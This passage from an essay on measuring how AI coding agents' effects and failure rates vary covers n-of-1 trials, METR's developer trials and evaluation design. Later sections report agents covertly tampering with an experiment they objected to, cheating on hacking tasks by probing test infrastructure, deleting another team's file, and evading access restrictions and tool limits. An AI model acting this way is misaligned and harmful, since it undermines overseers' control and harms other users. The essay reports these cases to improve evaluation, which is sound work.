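Without such an experiment, the model's own randomness may help. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, point out that a chatbot could have answered the same request differently, so each response is a tiny experiment. They propose logging one alternative response that the user did not see, along with its probability relative to the one the user saw. With these records, a company can estimate how a feature of its chatbot's responses, such as friendliness, affects users, even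 if it has not recorded everything that influenced the response.

Their method measures the effect of friendly responses as the chatbot writes them, without using a causal forest. If those responses also tend to be longer, the estimate includes the effect of length. That may be the right estimate for a company deciding whether to make its chatbot friendlier, but it would not show whether friendliness itself made the difference.

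### What a forest leaves out

A causal forest looks for differences in the effect of a change, not in the level of the outcome. Suppose an agent fails in 75.5% of runs in two codebases and 5% in the rest, and a new instruction lowers each rate by 3 percentage points. A forest that worked perfectly would estimate the same effect in every codebase. Its estimates would not show that two codebases had a serious problem, so the team would still need to compare the failure rates, for example with a multilevel model.

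The forests described above measure effects in percentage points, so they would show a difference in effect even if an instruction halved the odds of failure everywhere. A team can check for this by comparing the forest with a risk model that uses only one score, the overall chance of failure. If the forest predicts effects no better than the risk model, the differences probably come from the baseline failure rates.

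A forest can also use only the characteristics that someone recorded. In the school data, the estimated effects differed greatly between schools, but the recorded characteristics explained little of this. The same could happen with codebases if an instruction clashes with an undocumented build script in one project and an old convention in another. The forest would then estimate roughly the average effect for both projects, even if the team added many more codebases. To measure the instruction's effect in either project, the team would have to run the agent there with and without it.

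## How n-of-1 trials measure an effect in a single case

An n-of-1 trial measures a treatment's effect directly in a single case, such as one patient or one codebase. A causal forest would instead estimate that effect from many other cases, each usually seen once. In a medical n-of-1 trial, one patient takes each treatment repeatedly, in random order, and the doctor compares the patient's results under each.

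### Pairs of periods in one patient

Araujo, Julious and Senn (2016), in *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials*, trace the idea of n-of-1 trials, which predates the name, to Cushny and Peebles, who gave residents of an asylum in Kalamazoo three possible sleeping drugs on several nights each, with untreated nights in between. They did not randomise the order of the drugs. The statistician known as Student later used their data in the paper that introduced the t-test.

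The modern n-of-1 trial dates from 1986, when Guyatt, Sackett and colleagues tested the method on a patient with uncontrolled asthma. Their paper, *Determining Optimal Therapy*, argued that results from group trials may be hard to apply to an individual. *A clinician's guide for conducting randomized trials in individual patients* describes the standard design. The patient goes through pairs of treatment periods, one on the drug and one on a matching placebo, in random order, and neither the patient nor the doctor knows which is which. *N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research* (De Carvalho, Simões and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 2,000 patients have since taken part in published n-of-1 trials.

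The simplest analysis counts the pairs in which the patient did better on the drug. If the drug does nothing, each pair has a 50% chance of favouring it, because only the random order decides which of the two periods gets the drug. The probability that six pairs all favour the same treatment, whichever one it is, is then

2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031

A test that only counts which way each pair goes needs at least six pairs to give a two-sided p-value below 0.05, and all six must go the same way. With five pairs that all agree, the p-value is 0.063. If one pair goes the other way, the trial needs at least nine pairs.

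A trial of six pairs can easily miss a useful drug. If the patient does better on the drug in 80% of pairs, the chance of doing better on it in all six is 0.8⁶, or 26%. A t-test on the sizes of the differences can detect an effect with fewer pairs, but it requires assumptions about how those differences vary.

Araujo and colleagues point out that the design also requires a long-lasting condition and a treatment with reversible effects. If an antibiotic cures an infection in the first period, there is nothing left to measure in the second.

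### Carryover

Even a reversible effect may take time to fade. An effect that persists into a later period is called carryover, and it usually makes the treatments look more alike than they are.

Suppose a drug lowers a symptom score by 4 points in the period when the patient takes it and by another 2 points in the next period. The table shows the average change from the untreated score under different designs, ignoring the first period:

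| Design | Drug periods | Placebo periods | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict alternation of drug and placebo | −4 | −2 | −2 |
| Random order within pairs | −4.5 | −1.5 | −3 |
| A separate coin toss for every period | −5 | −1 | −4 |
| An untreated period before every measured one | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Two periods in a row, measuring only the second | −6 | 0 | −6 |

Alternation does worst because every placebo period follows a drug period. The untreated period in the fourth row is a washout, which gives the drug time to wear off. The design in the last row also avoids carryover from the other treatment, but it measures the total effect of staying on the drug, including the 2 points that arrive late. A trial of nicotine gum for ulcerative colitis similarly measured patients only in the later part of each period. Its seven patients had two two-week periods on nicotine and two on placebo.

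Guo and Liang (2026), in *Experimental Design When N Equals One*, worked out which designs measure such effects most precisely. Their model describes the outcome in period t as

Yₜ = α + β₁Zₜ + β₂Zₜ₋₁ + … + β_K Zₜ₋K₊₁ + εₜ

Here Zₜ is 1 if the patient takes the drug in period t and 0 otherwise, K is the number of periods in which one dose has an effect, and εₜ is noise. In the example, K is 2, β₁ is −4 and β₂ is −2. A regression can estimate both coefficients, but not if the drug and no-drug periods strictly alternate, because the previous treatment is then always the opposite of the current one.

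The best design depends on which effect the experimenter wants to measure. To measure the effect of a single dose after a given delay, Guo and Liang recommend assigning treatment by a separate coin toss in each period. If the experimenter prefers fixed blocks, each should last about K periods. To measure the total effect of continuous treatment, blocks should be slightly longer, about K − 1 + √(K − 1) periods. With K = 5, blocks would last about five periods for the first effect and six for the second.

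Coin tosses are also the more robust choice when the experimenter wants to estimate several of these effects at once. But the theory covers long experiments, and in a trial with only 12 periods, coin tosses have about a 15% chance of assigning nine or more periods to the same treatment.

### Trends and repeated readings

Patients also get better or worse for reasons unrelated to treatment. Suppose a patient's symptom score falls by 1 point each period whatever the treatment. Three drug periods followed by three placebo periods would make the placebo look 3 points better. Strict alternation, starting with the drug, would reduce this error to 1 point. Randomizing the order within each drug-placebo pair would remove it on average. This is a reason to use pairs when carryover is small.

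Autocorrelation means that measurements close together in time resemble one another, but an ordinary t-test assumes they are independent. De Carvalho and colleagues warn that ignoring autocorrelation can make an effect appear where none exists or hide a real one.

Wearable devices make this problem worse because they take so many readings. *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (Daza, 2026) describes a trial in which two researchers tested on themselves whether lack of sleep raises blood sugar. The trial had eight three-day periods. In the sleep-deprivation periods, the participant slept no more than four hours on the first night and at least six on each of the next two, to recover. A sensor recorded blood sugar about 103 times a day.

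If neighbouring readings had a correlation of 0.9 that faded steadily with time, 103 readings would give about as precise an estimate of the day's average as five independent ones. The treatment could change only between the eight periods, however many readings the sensor took.

Only one of the two researchers collected enough data to analyse. The first model estimated that sleep deprivation raised blood sugar by about 1%, with a p-value of 0.023. After the researchers adjusted the model, other variables explained most of the variation and the p-value for sleep deprivation was 0.66. The change shows how much a single-person result can depend on the model, but it does not prove that sleep deprivation has no effect, because the researchers adjusted the model after seeing the data.

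### Why one comparison per person is not enough

Most clinical trials are parallel trials, which give each patient one treatment. *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine* (Senn, 2018) argues that these trials cannot show whether individuals respond differently, although researchers often divide the patients into "responders" and "non-responders".

In Senn's example, 60% of people with a headache are free of pain two hours after taking paracetamol, compared with 50% after a placebo. The drug might work for everyone 60% of the time, or every time for 60% of people. One headache per person cannot distinguish these cases, but two can:

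| | Works for everyone 60% of the time | Works every time for 60% of people |
|---|---|---|
| Relief from a single headache | 60% | 60% |
| Relief both times | 36% | 60% |
| Relief once out of twice | 48% | 0% |
| No relief either time | 16% | 40% |

An agent's 2% failure rate is ambiguous in the same way. If no patient responds consistently, a search for genes that identify responders would be futile.

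Senn also describes a real trial in which 71 patients took a drug at two different doses. Twenty responded to both doses, 29 to neither, 14 only to the higher dose and eight only to the lower one. Drugs do not normally work at a low dose and fail at a higher one, so the most likely explanation for the eight is that a patient's response varies from one occasion to the next.

The patients were still somewhat consistent. Twenty responded to both doses, while about 13 would have if responses to the two doses had been unrelated. But this doesn't show that the drug worked better in some patients than in others. Those 20 may have had milder illness and might have improved on a placebo too, in which case the patients differed in their level of illness and not in the drug's effect.

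To find differences in effect, researchers must repeat the whole comparison between treatment and control in each patient. Suppose each patient's true effect is δ + dᵢ, where δ is the average effect and dᵢ is the patient's departure from it. One comparison gives

Dᵢ = δ + dᵢ + noise

The variance of these results across patients is ω² + v, where ω² is the variance of the true effects and v is the variance of the noise. One comparison per patient isn't enough to separate the two. If each patient has two comparisons, the noise is independent between them but the true effect dᵢ is the same, so the covariance between a patient's first and second results is ω².

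A trial in which every patient takes each treatment once is therefore not enough to measure the effect in one patient. *Digital N-of-1 Trials and their Application in Experimental Physiology* (2024) explains that taking more measurements within each period doesn't solve the problem, because that is not the same as starting and stopping the treatment again. If the patient has an unusually good week, it affects every measurement taken that week.

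Labelling patients as responders can make a trivial effect look important. Suppose patients' improvement without a drug averages zero, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and doctors count anyone who improves by at least 5 points as a responder. If the drug adds 1 point for everybody, the share of responders rises from 31% to 34%. This rise doesn't mean that a few patients benefit substantially and the rest do not, because every patient gained the same 1 point. Liu, Senn and Howard (2025), in *Response to letter to the editor*, criticise analyses of this kind in Alzheimer's trials.

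A parallel trial can give some evidence that an effect varies. It can show that the average effect differs between groups, such as men and women. Also, if outcomes are much more spread out with the treatment than without it, the effect has probably varied, as *Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation of clinical benefits of treatments* acknowledges. The spread gives no such evidence when the outcome is either failure or success, because the failure rate then determines the variance.

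### Pooling a series of trials

When many patients complete n-of-1 trials with the same design, a multilevel model can estimate the average effect and the spread of individual effects together.

Suppose 12 patients complete three pairs each, and the drug lowers symptoms by 3 points on average. A single pair's difference varies around the patient's own effect with a variance of 12, so chance contributes 12/3 = 4 to the variance of the patients' averages. If the observed variance of those averages is 8, the remaining 4 is the estimate of ω², which gives an estimated standard deviation of 2 points for the true effects. If the true effects are normally distributed, the drug makes about 7% of patients worse.

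The model also improves the estimate for each patient through shrinkage. The weight on the patient's own result is

ω² / (ω² + v/k)

where k is the number of pairs. With three pairs, it is 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5. A patient whose symptoms fell by 7 points gets an estimate of 5, halfway to the average of 3. With 12 pairs, the weight would be 0.8 and the estimate 6.2.

The right standard error depends on the purpose of the trial. For the average effect in these 12 patients, it is √(12/36) = 0.58 points. For patients in general, it is √(8/12) = 0.82, because another 12 patients would have different individual effects. Even with unlimited pairs per patient, the second figure could not fall below √(4/12) = 0.58 without more patients.

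A series this small gives little information about how much the effect varies between patients. In the example, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation of the true effects runs from almost zero to more than 4 points, so the drug might work equally well in everyone or harm about a quarter of patients.

### From patients to codebases

The hardest problem in an n-of-1 trial is that a patient cannot return to the condition they were in before the first dose. A trial of an agent can avoid this problem because a team can save the exact state of a codebase and restore it before every run. If the saved state includes everything a run can change, earlier runs cannot affect later ones, so the trial needs no washout period and all the runs can happen at the same time.

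Runs from the same state still differ by chance, so the team must repeat them. Suppose a new instruction lowers the failure rate on a task from 30% to 10%. If the team compared single runs in pairs, both runs would fail or both would succeed in 66% of the pairs, so six pairs would be very unlikely to all favour the same condition. The team should instead compare the two failure rates, which would take about 62 runs with the instruction and 62 without for 80% power.

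Those runs would establish the effect on one task. To measure the effect in the codebase, the team should sample tasks from it and run each one both ways. Each task then corresponds to a pair of periods in a patient's trial, and the effect may vary between tasks. Running a single task a thousand times would miss that variation, just as measuring a patient a thousand times in the same week would miss variation between periods.

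Restoring the files does not undo everything an agent may have done, such as saving notes to a memory outside the codebase, sending messages or changing a live database. Giving each run a separate copy of the memory prevents notes from carrying over. The supplier may also update the model during the experiment. Mixing the two kinds of run in random order makes an update less likely to be mistaken for the effect being measured.

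Experiments with real users and live projects cannot start again from a saved state:

| Comparison | What persists | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|
| Two models, instructions or scaffolds on copies of a codebase | Nothing, if the team restores files, memory and services | Repeated runs from the same state |
| Two versions of an agent in a live repository | Merged code and saved notes | Random assignment of tasks, with separate memories |
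| Two versions of an agent with the same user | The user's habits and expectations | Random assignment of sessions or longer blocks |
| Training for the user | The skill itself | Different starting dates for different users |

Only the first comparison is completely free of carryover. In the second, a badly designed function written by one version of the agent may slow down the other version a week later. In the third, a user who has learned to give precise directions to one version will probably give them to the other as well. *Response heterogeneity* describes a similar problem with psychological therapies, whose effects may not wash out between treatments. In the last comparison, the user cannot unlearn the skill and so cannot return to an untreated condition.

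*Personalization of Large Foundation Models for Health Interventions* (Konigorski, Vedder and colleagues, 2026) proposes using n-of-1 trials to adapt an AI system to a user. For example, the system could switch between answering with and without memory across sessions, then compare the user's satisfaction or success at tasks under each condition. The paper reports no results for this proposal. Satisfaction could be a poor outcome measure if the user can tell which version is running, and the memory condition would change over time as the system accumulates notes from earlier sessions.

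### METR's trial of developers

The best-known trial of AI coding tools has the structure of an n-of-1 series. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced open-source developers to work on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

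Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, with even odds, whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, both now long out of date.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). The developers had expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20%. Self-reports would therefore have got the direction of the effect wrong, even though the developers had just worked both with and without AI.

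The analysis used a regression:

ln(time) = a + b × AI + c × ln(predicted time without AI) + error

AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not, and the proportional change in time is eᵇ − 1. The predictions adjust for task difficulty. By chance, the tasks with AI were slightly harder, with an average predicted time of 116 minutes, compared with 106 for the tasks without it. Without the adjustment, the tasks with AI took 34% longer than those without it.

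The trial differed from a medical n-of-1 trial. Developers knew when they could use AI, and they chose the order of their tasks after learning the assignments. If they did the tasks without AI when they had more energy, AI would look worse than it was. There was also no washout period between tasks, so what a developer learned about the codebase in one task could help with the next. To check for one kind of lasting effect, learning to use AI, Becker and colleagues left out up to the first eight AI tasks from each developer, and the slowdown hardly changed.

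The trial also measured the effect of allowing developers to use AI, rather than the effect of using it. In the screen recordings that the researchers labelled, developers used no AI in 16% of the tasks where it was allowed, and used it in three of 54 tasks where it was prohibited.

Becker and colleagues also estimated the effect for each developer and found that 75% of them were slower with AI. Chance would produce roughly the same split if AI slowed everyone equally, so this result doesn't establish that the other quarter were not slowed. The confidence interval for the average implies a standard error of about 0.08 on the log scale. A typical developer did about a sixteenth of the tasks, so the standard error for one developer's estimate is four times as large, or about 0.32. If AI slowed all 16 developers by exactly 19%, about 71% of the individual estimates would show a slowdown, which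 is 11 developers compared with the 12 found in the trial.

The trial would have needed about 400 tasks from one developer to have 80% power to detect a 19% slowdown for that developer. At two hours per task, this is 800 hours, and the AI tools would have changed before the developer finished. A team testing an agent can complete 400 runs far more quickly, so getting a precise estimate is much more practical for one codebase than for one developer.

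### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results in February. They cover more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

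The estimates suggest that AI had become more helpful, but METR considers them unreliable because the data leave out some developers and tasks. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

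Random assignment allows a fair comparison among the tasks developers submit, but it cannot correct for tasks they leave out. Suppose a developer's tasks are equally long, and AI shortens half of them by 40% and makes no difference to the rest. The average reduction is then 20%. If the developer holds back half of the tasks that AI would shorten, only a third of the submitted tasks benefit, and the measured average falls to 13%.

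Other problems arose after the coin toss. Some developers were less likely to finish the tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers abandon the hardest tasks when they cannot use AI, the no-AI tasks they do finish are easier, which makes AI look less helpful. Developers also found it hard to record their time when they worked on something else while an agent was running.

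METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger than the estimates, which seems likely given the direction of the selection, but the data can't be used to determine how much larger. METR is considering an alternative in which each developer uses AI for every task or for none. This would stop developers from choosing tasks according to the coin toss, but the trial could no longer estimate individual effects because it wouldn't compare each developer's work with and without AI.

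### The highest of many estimates

In March 2026, a writer called TFD used METR's public data to look for differences between tasks and developers. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found that AI reduced the time per task by 6% overall, by 12% for tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and by 5% for the others.

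The comparison between tasks is weak evidence. TFD first tried the predicted saving as a continuous variable, got odd results, and then chose a cut point that gave a larger difference. TFD discloses this choice, which was meant to produce figures that leaned toward large savings, in order to explore how much selection might matter. But choosing the cut point for its results probably exaggerated the gap.

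To compare developers, TFD used a multilevel model in which both the typical time and the effect of AI could vary by developer. The average time saving in this model was 7%, and the highest estimate for any developer was 25%.

The highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high, because it tends to reflect random error in its favour as well as a large effect. METR's confidence interval for the 47 new developers implies that an estimate from one developer's tasks would have a standard error of about 0.43 on the log scale, or a factor of roughly 1.5. If AI saved all 57 developers exactly 7% of their time, the highest of 57 separate estimates would typically show a saving of about two thirds.

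TFD's figure of 25% is much lower because the multilevel model had already shrunk the estimates toward the average. If the model has the right spread of effects and the effects follow a normal distribution, the figure needs no further correction for being the highest. But the spread may be poorly estimated, since each developer did only about 14 tasks. If the model overestimates the spread, it shrinks the estimates too little and 25% is too high. If it underestimates the spread, the developer who benefited most may have saved more than 25%. TFD reports no margin of error for the spread or for the 25%.

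TFD also used the 25% in a rough calculation of what the trial might have found without selection. The calculation assumes that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest savings, which gives an overall saving of 20%. TFD does not offer this as a best guess, and any error in the 25% carries over into the 20%. A better test of the 25% would be to give the same developer a new set of randomly assigned tasks and estimate the effect from those alone.

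## Designing deployment evaluations that can find differences

An experiment in one codebase shows how an agent behaves there. A developer about to release an agent into thousands of codebases can test it in only some of them, and has to choose which ones, how many runs to make in each and what to report. These choices should depend on how the developer will use the results.

### When an average is enough

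Consider again the two companies whose agents both fail in 2% of runs, one of them mostly because of two bad codebases out of 100. Suppose a run saves $10 worth of work on average and a failure costs $400:

| Where the agent runs | Failure rate | Average gain per run |
|---|---|---|
| Company with equal rates, all codebases | 2% | +$2 |
| Company with two bad codebases, all codebases | 2% | +$2 |
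| The same company, 98 ordinary codebases | 0.5% | +$8 |
| The same company, two bad codebases | 75.5% | −$292 |

If a company can only deploy the agent everywhere or nowhere, it needs only the average, and both companies should deploy. But if the company with two bad codebases can keep the agent out of them, its gain rises from $2 to $7.84 per planned run. Knowing the group rates is therefore worth $5.84 per planned run to this company and nothing to the other.

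A developer releasing one model to everyone often has to choose between releasing it everywhere and not releasing it at all. In that case, the right measure is an average that weights each failure by its harm. If harms add up, ten failures that each waste an hour do the same total damage whether they affect one user or ten. An average is also more precise than any group's rate because it uses all the data, and it leaves no room to search through subgroups for a convenient result.

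The harm weights can matter more than the averaging. Rabanser and colleagues give each violation a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. They score an agent's safety as 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations. An agent that commits the worst kind of violation in 1% of runs scores 0.99, and so does one that commits the mildest kind in 4%. If deleting a customer's database is 1,000 times as bad as a mild violation, the first agent does 250 times as much harm. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because combining it with other measures would hide rare catastrophes.

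Failure rates by group matter most when a minority of users bears most of the harm. An agent can have a low average failure rate and still fail most of the time in one codebase. A developer might therefore require a failure rate below 5% in every group, whatever the average. Where the agent usually fails, the developer could warn users, require approval for risky actions or withhold the agent.

Such a rule takes a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that one group's failure rate is below 5%, a developer needs 59 independent runs without a failure. Even if the true rate were 1% in every group, about 45% of groups would have at least one failure in 59 runs and miss the standard. With 181 runs per group and up to four failures allowed, 96% of groups would pass at that same rate, but testing 30 groups would take 5,430 runs. Dividing users into finer groups protects smaller minorities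 but requires even more runs.

### Many codebases or many runs

Suppose an agent has a serious problem in 2% of a large population of codebases. The chance that a random sample of n codebases includes none of the affected ones is 0.98ⁿ, which is 36% for 50 codebases and 5% for 150. Running the agent more times in each sampled codebase doesn't change these figures.

Spreading the runs too thinly causes a different problem, because a single failure could be due to chance. The table compares ways to divide 1,000 runs if the other 98% of codebases have a failure rate of 0.5% and the developer flags any codebase with at least two failures. It gives the chance of flagging at least one bad codebase:

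| Codebases × runs in each | If bad codebases fail in 75.5% of runs | If bad codebases fail in 20% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 × 20 | 64% | 61% |
| 100 × 10 | 87% | 72% |
| 200 × 5 | 98% | 65% |
| 500 × 2 | 99.7% | 33% |

Extreme problems are easiest to find with many codebases and few runs in each, while milder problems take more runs per codebase. The developer doesn't know in advance which kind to expect, so 100 to 200 codebases is a sensible compromise for this budget. The runs in each codebase should use different tasks, since near-copies of one task mostly repeat the same information. Repeating a few tasks several times in some codebases shows how much of the variation comes from the agent's own inconsistency.

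### How 10,000 runs can count as 246

Runs from one codebase resemble one another, so they say less about other codebases than the same number of independent runs would. The design effect measures this loss. With m runs in each codebase, it is

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

with the ICC on the scale of zeros and ones. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would estimate the average equally well. If the ICC is 0.4 and a developer makes 100 runs in each of 100 codebases, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.4 = 40.6, and the 10,000 runs are worth about 246 independent ones.

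If runs in the same codebase have an intraclass correlation of 0.4, even unlimited runs in the same 100 codebases would be worth only 100/0.4 = 250 independent runs. Ten runs in each of 1,000 codebases, or 10,000 runs in total, would be worth 2,174. The precision lost to this correlation matters only if the developer wants to generalise beyond the codebases it tested.

Nobody has a good general estimate of the ICC for agent failures. Russo's 0.39 is for how long pull requests wait, which depends on reviewers as well as agents. In the session logs that Tang and colleagues studied, the ICC for misalignment would be about 0.18 if stable differences between repositories explain the whole pattern. At 0.18, the 10,000 runs would give about as much information as 530 independent runs. A developer can estimate the ICC with a small pilot before choosing a design.

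Adding a codebase usually costs more than adding a run, because someone has to set up its software and write tests. If a new codebase costs C times as much as a run, the most precise average for a fixed budget comes from about

√(C × (1 − ICC) / ICC)

runs per codebase. With C = 20, this is five or six runs if the ICC is 0.4 and about 20 if it is 0.05.

### What zero failures can prove

If an agent's true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 runs, this chance is 5% when p is about 1%. A tester who sees no failures in 300 runs can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit after n runs with no failures is about 3/n.

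Verifying a high safety standard by testing alone takes many runs. Rabanser and colleagues cite SIL 4, an industrial standard that requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. Showing that an agent meets it would take about 300,000 independent runs without a dangerous failure.

The limit on the failure rate is much weaker when the runs come from few codebases. Suppose a developer sees no failures in 100 runs in each of 100 codebases. If the 10,000 runs were independent, the limit would be 0.03%. But a random sample of 100 codebases has about a 5% chance of missing a problem that affects 3% of codebases. If the agent failed in 75.5% of runs in the affected codebases and never elsewhere, its overall failure rate would be about 2.3%. So even 10,000 runs without a failure would not rule out an average failure rate of 2% with 95% confidence.

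Pooling several models can mislead in the same way. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put agents in a simulated AI lab that planned to run an experiment the agent had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly tampered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, Kimi K2.6 did something covert in one of 20, and the other ten models did nothing covert in 200 runs combined. Those 200 runs support an upper limit of about 1.5% on the ten models' average rate of covert action, but the limit for any one of them, with only 20 runs, is about 14%.

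Lynch and colleagues say that 20 runs are enough to show that a behaviour recurs but not to rank models. The 95% interval for Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate runs from 34% to 74%. They also found the scenario by searching for failures, especially with Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini, so another model's low rate may only mean that nobody searched as hard for a version in which that model fails.

### From the tested mix to the expected mix

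Once a developer has failure rates for all groups, it can weight each by that group's expected share of the work, estimated from usage records or customers' plans. In the earlier calculation, reweighting raised the expected failure rate from the benchmark average of 1.9% to 7.3% for a firm with more work on production systems.

Reweighting doesn't make up for a lack of data, however. For an estimate built from group rates pₖ, each from nₖ independent runs, the standard error is

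√( Σ wₖ² × pₖ(1 − pₖ)/nₖ )

where wₖ is the group's share of future runs. If 900 of 1,000 test runs were on new projects and only 100 on production systems, the 7.3% has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. With 300 and 700 runs, it would be 0.8 points. When runs in a group share codebases, the developer should also multiply that group's term under the square root by its design effect.

The allocation of runs that estimates the average most precisely can leave small groups with too few runs. If 2% of the work is in an uncommon programming language, a proportional sample of 1,000 runs includes only 20 in that language. The developer could make 200 runs in that language instead and still give them a weight of 2% in the average. The average would be slightly less precise, but the developer would have a usable estimate for those users. Publishing the rate for each group also lets customers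 apply their own weights.

Weighting the results cannot correct for testing the wrong scaffold. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 39 tasks that involved rerunning the code behind scientific papers. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% with the Codex scaffold and 51.3% with CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task with CORE-Agent, so the scaffold alone does not explain GPT-5.4's lower score. A firm should test the exact combination of model and scaffold it plans to deploy.

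The causes of failure also differed by scaffold. Of 18 failures in which an agent calculated the wrong quantity, 14 occurred with CORE-Agent, while all six failures to install required software occurred with another scaffold, OpenCode. Recording each failure's cause and setting can therefore help evaluators identify remedies that they could not identify from the rates alone.

Nadgir and colleagues also tested whether high scores carried over to other research fields, which is one of the conditions for reweighting. The Codex agents still did well on 19 tasks, mostly from physics and engineering. GPT-5.4's success rate was 89.5%, but with so few tasks the interval runs from 69% to 97%, so the test could have missed a substantial drop.

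### Confirming suspicions and randomising the rollout

Suppose a developer makes five runs in each of 200 codebases. If 2% of codebases are bad, with a failure rate of 75.5%, about four of them will have two or more failures. But if the agent fails in 5% of runs everywhere, four or five codebases will have two or more failures by chance. The developer can tell these cases apart by making 20 new runs in each codebase that had two or more failures. The agent should fail about 15 times in a bad codebase and about once in an unlucky one. This takes only about 100 more runs.

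After this check, the developer can report how much the true rates seem to vary after accounting for chance, along with the worst groups, their intervals and the number of groups compared. The estimates for the worst groups should come from the new runs or from a model with shrinkage.

A developer can gather further evidence during the release by choosing at random which codebases get the new version first. This allows a fair comparison with codebases still on the old version. If volunteers get the new version first, the results describe only volunteers. The developer can stop the rollout if severe failures exceed a limit set beforehand.

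Assigning each codebase to a single agent version keeps one version's code and notes from affecting the other's results, but it takes more runs. Detecting a drop in the failure rate from 10% to 6% takes about 1,440 independent runs. Assigning whole codebases, with 20 runs in each, raises this to about 2,800 if the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.05 and 12,400 if it is 0.4. Assigning tasks at random within each codebase takes far fewer runs and is better when one version's work is unlikely to affect the other's results.

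A change that works well on average should still be checked by group. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks with three prompts of increasing strictness about cheating. The average rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the rate rose in four models. The study audited 1,518 runs, one for each combination of model, task and prompt, so each model had only 23 runs per prompt, and chance could explain a rise of two or three cases. A developer who uses one of those four models should repeat the comparison with that model before adopting the stricter prompt.

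Under stricter prompts, the models' cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions toward probing the test infrastructure. A monitor that detected only web searches would have overstated the improvement.

Different questions call for different methods:

| Question | Suitable method | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| How often will the agent fail overall? | Group rates weighted by the expected mix | Runs in every large group |
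| Do failure rates differ between codebases? | Multilevel model | Many codebases, with repeated runs |
| Does a feature of the setting cause failures? | Factorial experiment | A way to change that feature |
| Does a change help one named group less? | Interaction test planned in advance | At least four times as many runs as for an equally large average effect |
| Which characteristics go with larger effects? | Causal forest compared with a simple regression | Plenty of failures and whole codebases held out |
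| Does a change help in this codebase? | Repeated runs there with and without it | A saved state to restore |
| Is a severe failure rare enough? | Upper limit on the rate | Very many independent runs |

### What published evaluations disclose

Rabanser and colleagues come closer than most to measuring variation. They tested 15 models on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, running each task five times and rewording each one in five ways. They also made tools fail at random and changed details such as the format of dates. Their measure of consistency is the average over tasks of

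(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent solved the task. An agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 1. If it instead has an even chance on every task, the true score is 0, so the measure separates two agents with the same accuracy. Five runs blur the distinction somewhat, because an agent with an even chance on every task would typically score about 0.2.

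This is variation between runs, which a developer cannot use to decide where to restrict an agent. The robustness scores are also hard to interpret by group. They divide accuracy under altered conditions by the original accuracy, so a ratio of 0.9 could mean a small loss on every task or complete failure on a tenth of the tasks the agent used to solve. Rabanser and colleagues break some results down by task difficulty and type of violation. But they used one scaffold per benchmark, and a single simulated airline can't show how much agents' behaviour differs between companies.

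In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In one example from a news report by Faisal (2026), an agent that had to free up storage deleted a 9,100 MB file another team was using. The tracker's headline score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%.

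An average over 25 scenarios can hide large differences between them. If an agent cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24, its score would be 4%, about the same as Opus 5.5's. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% could come from cheating in a fifth of runs in a single scenario. According to Faisal, the 25 scenarios cover 11 environments, Gray Swan runs each variant five times, and the interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also publishes results for each environment, so readers can see whether a model's cheating is concentrated in a few of them.

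The headline score weights every scenario equally, which is unlikely to match the mix of work at any firm. A firm could reweight the environments, but it would have to judge their relevance without seeing the test items, which Gray Swan keeps private so that they stay out of training data. Keeping them private is reasonable despite this drawback, because a leaked test would soon be useless.

Incident reports can help a firm decide what to test for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups cases into four categories: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link shorteners to evade limits on a web tool. To compare settings, though, the firm would also need to know how many runs gave the agent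 an opportunity to take each action.

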